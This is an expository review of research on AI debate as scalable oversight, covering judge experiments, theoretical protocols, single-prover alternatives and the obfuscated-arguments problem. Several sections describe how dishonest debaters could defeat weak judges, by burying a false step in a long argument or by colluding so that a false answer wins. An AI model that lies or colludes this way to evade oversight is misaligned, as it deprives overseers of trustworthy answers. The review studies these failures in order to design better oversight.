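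Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy is probably an easy baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage, since developers tune language models to answer questions rather than assess debates. Training the judges to assess debates might improve the results.

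They found a more useful advantage when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without an article. When it chose wrongly, weak judges caught the mistake much more often if an opponent argued back. An opponent also made judges somewhat less likely to agree with the model when it chose correctly, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding false answers might accept that.

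*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best current evidence that debate can bridge a reasoning gap. The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. The study compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

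The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column below shows how often the judge had worked through the answer itself, among reviewed transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked the answer: consultancy → debate |
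|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

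The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, it fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. In all three successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong answers matters most if the verdicts are used for training, because it rewards bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Since both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The pairs where debate helped were also the most capable.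 The researchers present their rule as a hypothesis based on five cases.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the first judge with a copy of the debaters' model. The consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but the debate score stayed at about 0.84. In the successful pairs, judges who saw a critic finished within three points of the critic's own score. Debate therefore seems to have raised the judge to the critic's level but not noticeably above it. A judge who copied the critic would have scored about the same, although the transcripts indicate that these judges did check. Copying is only safe if the critic is trying to be right, and the critics in this experiment were free to say what they thought.

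### Why extra rounds made no difference

In the theory, each further statement extends the range of questions a debate can settle, but extra rounds added almost nothing in the experiments. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the rebuttals in their successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change.

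This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these questions may need only one exchange. A program is correct if it gives the right output for every valid input, so a critic can show that it is wrong by naming one input on which it fails. In the notation of the 2018 theorem, this is the two-statement form ∃x ∀y, where the proposer offers a program x and the critic replies with an input y. If the judge can check that input, a third statement adds nothing. Similarly, a single quotation may settle a question about a story.

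The models may also have been unable to use a longer exchange, as Irving says of current models in general. Either way, the experiments support the value of one good critic, but they are not evidence for the theorem's more ambitious claim that many rounds let a judge settle far harder questions than a single critique would.

### Which assumptions the experiments test

No study here tests the 2018 theorem as a whole, which would require debaters to narrow their disagreement to one small claim and the judge to rule only on that claim. In these experiments, debaters didn't split claims into subclaims, and the judge decided the original question after reading everything. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original protocol is stricter in this respect. The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues test none of the theorem's premises. In the first, the arguments were written in advance and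 nobody could reply, and the second allowed only one round of counter-arguments. They show only that giving people opposing arguments doesn't automatically help.

Several studies show that real debaters fall short of the optimal play that the theory assumes. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Khan and colleagues found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of error in their human-judged debates. More skill might fix this, but it would also help dishonest debaters. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed some dishonest strategies. Developers had also trained the language models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. The experiments therefore show that honest debaters often beat the dishonest opponents available so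 far, but completeness requires them to beat every possible opponent.

The evidence about reliable judges is less direct, because the theorem needs a judge who is right about the small question left at the end, and accuracy on the original question doesn't measure that. Some of the judges' mistakes are still informative. In the human debates that went wrong, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side 38% of the time and stopped after a single round 25% of the time. In Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked less when they had a critic.

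The story experiments also made the judge's task easier than it would be in many real debates, because software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without this tool a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the false answer was correct. In effect, the judge had a reliable oracle for whether quotations were genuine, so the experiments don't test what happens without one.

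Two of the designs also depart from the zero-sum assumption. Elasky and colleagues allowed both debaters to win. Michael and colleagues gave each debater a score of log₂ p, where p is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 50%, both debaters score −1. If the judge is equally likely to end at 90% for either side, each debater's average score is about −1.74. Both debaters would rather leave the judge undecided than take that gamble, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. There is no sign that anyone exploited this, but the theorem doesn't cover games that aren't zero-sum.

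These studies don't test the later theorems either. None measured stability, or whether an honest debater can keep up with a liar who has much more computing power. Debates between copies of one model satisfy prover-estimator debate's condition that both sides share heuristics, but the studies didn't vary this condition, so they can't show how much it matters. Kenton and colleagues also note that debate theory's guarantees apply only to debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Their own debaters were existing models following instructions, as were the model debaters in the other experiments described here, except in the 2024 self-play study.

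### Could these experiments have found obfuscated arguments?

Irving replies to the experimenters that follow-on studies of scalable oversight, including those on debate, have been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. He thinks this is partly why too little experimental work has examined the problem in detail.

The designs of these experiments support his point. A flaw that neither debater can find is usually buried in an argument with many steps. In the story experiments, both debaters could search the whole text, and the researchers had selected questions on which careful readers agreed. Three rounds of 150 words also left little room for a long chain of reasoning. Even if obfuscated arguments were common in debates about difficult research questions, these experiments would probably have produced the same results.

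Elasky and colleagues say that the problem doesn't directly apply to their experiment. Part of their explanation is mistaken, because they say the analysis of prover-estimator debate assumes one argument and one rebuttal, when that protocol runs over many rounds. But they are right that their own protocol is different, since their proposer doesn't break its answer into subclaims. Their critics missed real flaws more often than they invented false ones. A missed flaw would be a case of obfuscation only if finding it would have taken far more computing power than the critic had. Hidden tests can show that a flaw exists, but not whether finding it would have taken that much computing power or just a little more effort.

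Irving explains in his reply why these results can't rule out obfuscated arguments as a problem, but his explanation isn't evidence that such arguments are common. To find out, he hopes to see more experiments with human participants and new sets of questions designed to expose the problem. Barnes wants much the same experiments, with trained judges and a high bar for success. Such experiments would be expensive. Michael expects that getting competitive results from debate will require the kind of investment AI companies now make in training on human feedback, with many people involved, because current models are not very good at debating or judging.

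## The view that the standard model of debate idealises the wrong things

Theorists and experimenters mostly picture debate as two opposed models arguing before a judge, each trying to win. Other researchers propose changing this picture before testing it, by adding learning, removing the second debater, or having the two models cooperate.

### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

In the 2018 proof, Alice finds a winning statement because she can calculate how the judge would rule on every possible debate. A model in training starts without that knowledge and has to learn it from verdicts, so training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that theorists have analysed the game for a known judge and largely ignored how debaters learn to play it.

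They also doubt that computing power is the main advantage AI will have over people. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases in NP, let alone PSPACE. They think a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such cases because it has learned regularities in the ones that nature produces.

Their own model is a game of T rounds. In each round:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives.
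2. Alice predicts the answer.
3. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments, with Alice defending her prediction and Bob attacking it.
4. The judge applies a fixed rule to the question and the arguments, and announces a verdict.
5. The true answer stays hidden.

The debaters don't know the judge's rule, only a set of rules that contains it. Under each rule in the set, the true answer to a question is the one Alice could defend against any reply. Lechner and colleagues count a mistake whenever Alice's prediction differs from the true answer. The verdict doesn't always show whether Alice made a mistake, because she can lose with a true answer that she defends badly, or win with a false one that Bob fails to refute.

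For opposed debaters, they propose measuring success by regret. Alice's regret is the number of rounds she loses, since she could win them all if she knew the rule. Bob's regret is the number he loses, excluding rounds in which Alice's argument was unbeatable. Alice can only be mistaken in a round where her argument was beatable, and every such round adds one to either her regret or Bob's. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the sum of the two regrets, so it stays small if both regrets do.

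### An example in which cooperation learns faster

Lechner and colleagues then construct a game in which this measure isn't enough. The game has one special question, e, and infinitely many ordinary ones. Each debater makes a single argument, either 0 or 1. On e, the judge announces the true answer, b, whatever the debaters argue. On ordinary questions the true answer is always 0, but Alice can defend it securely only by guessing a hidden bit that differs from question to question.

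| Question | Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob argues 0 | Verdict if Bob argues 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Either | b | b |
| Ordinary | Matches the hidden bit | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Doesn't match | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, however long the game lasts. They predict 0 on every ordinary question, guess the first time they see e, and remember the verdict.

Opposed debaters face a harder task, because Alice also has to win. If every question is ordinary and new, each hidden bit is a fresh coin flip, so Alice expects to lose T/2 rounds against a Bob who always argues 1. No strategy has a better worst case. Lechner and colleagues therefore count an Alice as optimal if she never expects to lose more than T/2 rounds. An Alice who ignores earlier verdicts and flips a coin every time she sees e meets this standard. If e comes up 100 times in a row, she makes about 50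 mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues say that opposed debaters cannot learn in such cases, but the example does not prove this. Another Alice could guess the first time she sees e and repeat the judge's verdict from then on. She expects to lose half a round on e and half of the ordinary rounds, at most T/2 in total. She is therefore optimal by the same standard, still opposes Bob, and makes at most one mistake. The problem is that this standard of optimality is too weak to exclude an Alice who ignores what she has seen.

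The cooperative result also assumes that debaters try to minimise mistakes. Nobody could reward that goal directly, because the true answers are hidden and in real oversight the developer doesn't know them either. A developer can reward a debater for winning because the verdict is visible. The result shows how much two well-meaning debaters could learn from a judge, but not how to make them well-meaning. It also depends on accurate verdicts, since in the same framework a few wrong ones can cause disproportionately many mistakes.

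### Replacing Bob with random checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, would remove Bob. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their alternative, a single untrusted AI, the prover, tries to convince a verifier. The verifier is a fast algorithm that can ask the human oracle a few questions.

A single prover can't always convince a verifier when the computation calls a black box. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million unpredictable judgements, every one of which must be right. The prover could lie about just one, so the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out a general method of avoiding this.

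Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer may alter the questions that follow, but only the answers changed directly count toward ε. They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

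Suppose a computation uses a million judgements and is robust to errors in 1% of them. The most economical protocol for such computations then works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the computation gives the claimed result when it uses the listed answers.
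4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, here 200, and asks the oracle whether the answers are right.

If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance further. If 1% or fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct.

How much work the verifier does depends on the protocol. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of judgements in the full computation, D the length of its longest chain of steps, and d the number of layers in which questions depend on earlier answers. The entries leave out logarithmic factors and the extra work needed to reduce the error further.

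| Protocol | Human judgements checked | Verifier's running time | Which provers it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Those limited to polynomial time |
| Robust computation, without cryptography | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | All |
| Oracle given by a low-degree polynomial | 1 | n | Those limited to polynomial time |

Doing without cryptography takes a lot of work. With ε at 1%, chains of 100 steps and a million judgements, the term εℓD alone is a million, although the verifier still rarely consults people. The last protocol doesn't need robustness, but it needs an oracle with a simple algebraic form, and nobody has shown that human judgement has such a form.

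In the circuit debate described earlier, by contrast, Bob points to one faulty gate and the judge checks only that gate. His search replaces the random checks and can find a single faulty gate among a million, so debate doesn't need robustness when Bob has unlimited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *How to Avoid Debate*, acknowledges that the earlier protocols require substantially more work from the verifier than debate does. It reduces that work by letting the verifier return the prover to an earlier state.

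### Does debate need a truthful model?

The demand for a truthful side can mean two things. Guan and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that one of the models will argue for the correct answer, which gives the verifier a powerful ally. They object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy. On this reading, the developer must establish in advance that a model is honest, and a developer who could do that would need debate much less.

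In the debate theorems, "honest" describes a strategy rather than a debater's character, and both debaters care only about winning. If Alice defends a false claim, Bob exposes it because that is how he wins, and he would lie if that worked better. When the rules assign the debaters opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, one of them always has the true answer to defend, whatever its character.

Chen and colleagues also use this second meaning. In their introduction they say debate depends on one of the models being "incentivized to be truthful", which Irving and colleagues themselves left as an empirical question. On this reading, the objection counts against transfer to real models but not against the theorems, which prove that the incentive exists under stated conditions. Bob's incentive to expose a lie is useless if he cannot find the lie, which is why equal ability matters. It is also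 useless if training never leads him to try.

### What if the debaters collude?

Two models might both prefer that a false answer be accepted. Bob could then argue for the true answer, as the rules require, but argue badly on purpose.

A second example from Lechner and colleagues shows what this would look like, although they designed it to make a point about learning. The same question comes up in every round, and Alice gives an answer with either a strong or a weak argument. The judge announces the true answer if she uses the strong argument and whatever Bob says if she uses the weak one.

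Suppose Bob always repeats Alice's answer. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the false answer and the weak argument. She wins the round, so she has no reason to change, and the false answer wins every later round too. Nobody could tell from the verdicts that anything is wrong. If Bob contradicts her instead, Alice keeps losing until she finds the true answer and the strong argument, after an average of 1.5 losses.

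When Bob agrees with Alice in a zero-sum contest, he gives up rounds he could win by contradicting her. Their arrangement is therefore not an equilibrium, and no other arrangement could raise both debaters' rewards. Collusion can last only if the debaters pursue something other than the reward, or if Bob never tries the refutation and so never learns that it would win. The theorems do not rule out either possibility. The second is the exploration problem from Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Using two copies of one model, the usual way to make the debaters equally able, might also make collusion easier, because copies could share the same aims and predict each other's moves.

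A single prover has no other model to collude with. The guarantees in *How to Avoid Debate* cover any strategy a lying prover might use, though two of the protocols assume that its computing power is limited. If the prover lies, the verifier will probably reject the claim, so the developer gets no answer rather than a false one. This is an advantage over debate when both debaters might be untrustworthy.

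But removing Bob doesn't make the human any more reliable. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that formal analyses of debate and of single-prover protocols both treat human judgements as correct by definition. They propose a single-prover model in which the person may make mistakes when carrying out a check.

### Letting the experts settle their own disagreement

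A judge who can't follow experts' arguments may do better if the experts first try to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a machine-learning conference paper from July 2026. They gave pairs of models difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed without being told to and exactly one was right.

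In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's, and the exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns. In a third condition, each model argued for its answer without seeing the other's arguments. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

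| Models | Judge alone | Better model alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and significantly so in 8. Debate did very badly, given that one of the two answers was always right and a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better when they read the two models' separate arguments than when they read a debate, which suggests that the exchange itself confused them.

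But the judges contributed very little to the collaborative result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models settle on the wrong answer. On average, a judge who always sided with the better model would have scored slightly higher than collaboration, although a real judge may not know which model is better. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

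Jiang and colleagues also prove that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough, provided the models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The proof assumes that as a judge's ability to answer questions falls towards zero, its choice between two debaters approaches chance. Debate theorists hope to weaken that link by reducing a hard question to a step that a weak judge can check. The models in this debate condition didn't break their claims into subclaims, so the experiment doesn't test whether doing so would help. The models also weren't well calibrated. Their scores imply that they mostly reported high confidence whether their current answer was right or wrong.

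The comparison also leaves out the danger debate is meant to address. Jiang and colleagues assume the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and they say a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both methods. For debate, that claim goes further than their evidence, because they used existing models and didn't train them to win. Like Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the study doesn't show how to get a truthful opinion from a model that has a reason to lie.

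### The debate theorists' reply

Debate theorists had already recognised the gap that Lechner and colleagues point out, and Irving's second question is about it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* narrows it a little with a protocol in which all parties agree at the start on the rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion, so the debaters don't have to work it out from verdicts. They still have to predict how people will answer the small questions at the end, whereas the theory assumes they have access to those answers.

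In reply to Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues argue that robustness is a special case of the stability condition in their own protocol. They measure stability by fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is low when thinly spread errors in the subclaims cannot easily flip the conclusion. Each subclaim is given a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights, which gives him a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking a false one.

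Suppose a conclusion rests on ℓ subclaims and is ε-robust. Overturning it takes more than εℓ errors, so a weight of 1/(εℓ) on each subclaim is enough. These weights sum to 1/ε, so ρ is at most 1/ε. Every conclusion that is robust in Chen and colleagues' sense is therefore also stable in this sense.

The reverse isn't true. A conclusion might depend entirely on one of a thousand subclaims. A single error can overturn it, so ε must be below 1/1000, and the random checks described above would number more than 2,000. But ρ is only 1, because Bob can put all the weight on the decisive subclaim and check it every time.

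This comparison covers only a single step, in which a fixed rule combines subclaims. Li and colleagues say that neither framework as a whole contains the other. Chen and colleagues' protocols require a complete description of the computation before the proof begins, but Alice can propose subclaims during a debate. Nobody knows how to write out the whole computation in advance for a task such as reviewing a research paper, and Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem for single-prover proofs.

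## Can an honest debater with limited computing power expose a lie?

The honest debater in the 2018 theorem has unlimited computing power, so it can find any flaw. Two copies of a language model have limited and roughly equal computing power. The honest copy can rely on winning only if finding a flaw doesn't take much more computation than creating one.

Cryptography provides a case where locating a lie takes enormously more computation than detecting it. A computer can multiply two large primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Quick tests can show that the product isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and claims that neither range contains one. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of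 these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could repeat the choice on narrower and narrower ranges until he had a factor. Nobody knows a practical way to do that, so he has to guess.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong and that a few of its steps must be wrong, but neither knows which ones. The argument is also too long for them to find a bad step by checking at random.

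### A false claim with one false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument for any false claim F. Alice needs a supply of statements that each have a 50% chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell. She picks one, P, and argues for F from the premises that P is true and that P implies F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the second premise is false exactly when P is true, so exactly one of her premises is false.

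Alice then uses two more such statements, Q and R, to split each premise in two.

| Subclaim | False only if |
|---|---|
| Q implies P | P is false and Q is true |
| If Q implies P, then P is true | P is false and Q is false |
| R implies that P implies F | P is true and R is true |
| If R implies that P implies F, then P implies F | P is true and R is false |

Whichever of P, Q and R are true, exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Alice can keep splitting, and after ten levels she has 1,024 subclaims, only one of which is false. If the judge checks one at random, he will miss the lie 99.9% of the time.

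In an ordinary argument, the liar's method is less exact. The liar looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and would support the answer if accepted. After many repetitions, either the liar is defending something true or the opponent has failed to challenge many false subclaims that support the answer.

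### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem while running debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer.

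The researchers changed the rules to counter dishonest tactics as they found them. For example, they made debaters state explicit claims to prevent evasive replies. But they had no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

The judge couldn't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. The researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each came to about 30 claims. At the ends of the branches they reached, the largest disagreement between the two sides was 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A liar facing a true argument can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest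 debater can when facing a false one, so the judge hears much the same exchange in both cases.

These debates show that people can build obfuscated arguments, but not how often they would decide a debate. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The researchers were less sure that the tactic helped in free-form debates, because a liar there had easier options, such as being ambiguous or changing the subject.

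They still reached a pessimistic conclusion, that debate can support only answers to questions in the class MA if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. For these questions, every "yes" has a short proof that a fast checker, which may make random choices, can verify. MA is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

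### Writing out every step

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, doubly-efficient debate, works within this limit. It gets its name from keeping down the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the basic version, Alice can't hide a flaw inside a large subclaim, because she has to write everything out:

1. Alice writes down every step of the computation that leads to her answer, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgement.
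2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person at most one question.

Bob can find a false step by going through the list, since each step is easy to check. This takes him about as long as carrying out the computation himself, however much computing power Alice used to design her lie.

The paper gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model's instructions are to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice quotes from each study to justify keeping it or dropping it, and Bob objects to one decision. A person then judges whether that study is clearly flawed, without having to read the rest of the review.

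People may disagree about the study, so another version has Alice state how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares the share who call it flawed with her figure. The table gives the resources required, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to a person. K measures how much small changes in the human answers can affect the final result.

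| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving debate, fixed human answers | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Full list of steps, fixed human answers | T log T | *l* log T | A constant number |
| Full list of steps, varying human answers | K²T log T | K² + *l* log T | K² |

The versions with a full list also rely on cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate.

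The number of human answers in the last row doesn't grow with T, but it can be large. With the constants in the paper's protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, because the protocol has to detect an error of about 0.2 percentage points in Alice's figure. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

The protocol also applies when Alice proposes the solution herself. She then has to supply a justification that people could verify if they had the time to read all of it. The work counted in the table doesn't include finding the solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that very capable systems may reach answers that have no such justification of practical length.

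### Splitting the argument brings the problem back

A 2024 post by the same team, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why writing everything out could be hopeless in practice. A model may learn a shortcut from a vast amount of training data and then use it in one step, but justifying that step to a person might mean going through much of the data.

Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full justification has a million steps. If Alice writes down only her own 1,000 steps and then expands the one that Bob disputes, the debate takes 2,000 steps. This shortcut can fail because Alice may claim to know things that neither debater knows. If one of her steps is wrong and Bob can't tell which, he has to expand all of them to be sure of catching her, which again takes a million steps.

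The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen, so he knows the factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, Bob has shown that Alice claims an ability she lacks.

This requires Bob to make up questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. For some problems built from cryptographic functions, making up even one such question is infeasible. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that the team had no useful way to define when two questions are similar enough for that answer to count against Alice, and mentioned a different protocol with better properties.

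### The moves of prover-estimator debate

That protocol was probably prover-estimator debate, which the team published a year later. Earlier recursive debates asked Bob to choose the false subclaim. Here he gives only probabilities, and Alice chooses where the debate goes next. She gains if she can show that his probabilities are wrong. The July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original theorem, has these moves:

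1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. The judge's software draws "true" or "false" at random with Bob's probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, and a known rule determines from their answers whether the claim holds.
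3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the round's stake times this result minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. If she said "about right", she receives nothing.
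5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from move 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
6. When the remaining claim is small enough, the judge rules on it. Alice's reward follows the same formula, with the judge's ruling in place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round by a fixed ratio ρ, the measure of stability from Li and colleagues' protocol. Bob is asked about combinations of subclaims because he may know more about them together than about any one of them. In the logic example above, he would call each subclaim 75% likely to be true but be certain that they aren't all true.

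### A debate in numbers

Suppose a claim is true only if all four of its subclaims are true. Alice splits it once and picks a subclaim, and the judge rules on that subclaim. For this claim ρ is 4, so the stakes are 1, 4 and 16 points. The table shows what Alice earns on average if she says the claim is true.

| Subclaims | Bob's estimates | Opening | After the split | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
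| All true | Claim 100%; all subclaims true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All true | Claim 0%; all subclaims true | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All true | Claim 0%; exactly one subclaim false, each 75% likely to be true | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One false, nobody knows which | Claim 0%; exactly one subclaim false, each 75% likely to be true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, Alice is honest. An honest Bob gives up 1 point. If he denies the claim and then admits that all the subclaims are true, his estimates contradict each other, and he loses 4 × (1 − 0) = 4 points. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that exactly one subclaim is false, but then he gives each subclaim a probability of 75%, which is 25 percentage points too low. Alice picks any subclaim and says "too low". The judge finds it true, and Bob loses 16 × (1 − 0.75) = 4 points.

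The stakes grow so that Bob can't avoid the penalty for a lie by spreading it across subclaims. His error on each subclaim can be as little as a quarter of his error on the main claim, but the next stake is four times as large, so he loses the same amount however many rounds he delays the penalty. This argument for completeness requires that Alice know the answer to every subclaim she raises and that her own argument be stable.

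In the last row, Alice is lying. If she picks a subclaim and says "too low", three times out of four the judge finds the subclaim true and she gains 4 points. One time in four the judge finds it false and she loses 16 × 0.75 = 12 points, so her average is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. If she had correctly called the claim false and could back that up with suitable subclaims, she would have earned at least 1 point.

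### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

In the last row of the table, Bob never learned which subclaim was false. He gave probabilities that reflected what both debaters knew, so Alice had no profitable bet against him. The general soundness proof extends this idea to cases where the debaters have partial knowledge of many subclaims.

The paper compares this with code review. A reviewer may not be able to find a bug in a large, tangled program, but can often tell that it probably has bugs and where they are likely to be. Alice then has to provide tests. If her program is sound and she has tested it well, her case for it will hold up even if Bob doubts each individual test. If it is full of bugs that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims, and she won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

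To prove that suitable probabilities always exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. They look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can distinguish his estimates from the true answers. If they find one, they shift his estimates in the direction it indicates and look for another. This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, and a standard result about that method limits how many corrections are possible before no such test is left. Alice's moves are such tests, so she can then gain almost nothing by betting against Bob. His final strategy consists of a limited number of calls to hers, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that he needs only comparable computing power.

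Nobody can use this procedure to build Bob, because each correction requires the true answers, and obtaining them would take exponential computing power, according to the paper. The proof shows only that a fairly small Bob exists, so he would still have to be found through training. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a lying Alice may still come out ahead on some of them.

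"Comparable" also needs qualifying. Leaving out a constant factor, the bound on Bob's size is

q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² / η²,

where d is the number of rounds, n the length of the question and η the average extra reward that Alice may still collect. To be useful, η has to be much smaller than the reward for honesty, which is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ when the final stake is scaled to 1. Suppose there are ten rounds with ten subclaims each, ρ is 2, and the developer wants at least 95% of answers to be right. The bound then exceeds 10²² even before multiplying by n, while the argument written out in full has only 10¹⁰ steps at the bottom. A trained Bob might need far less than this worst-case bound. But the theorem describes how Bob's costs grow as problems get larger, and for an argument of this size it doesn't promise that debating is cheaper than checking everything.

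### Does the protocol solve the problem Barnes raised?

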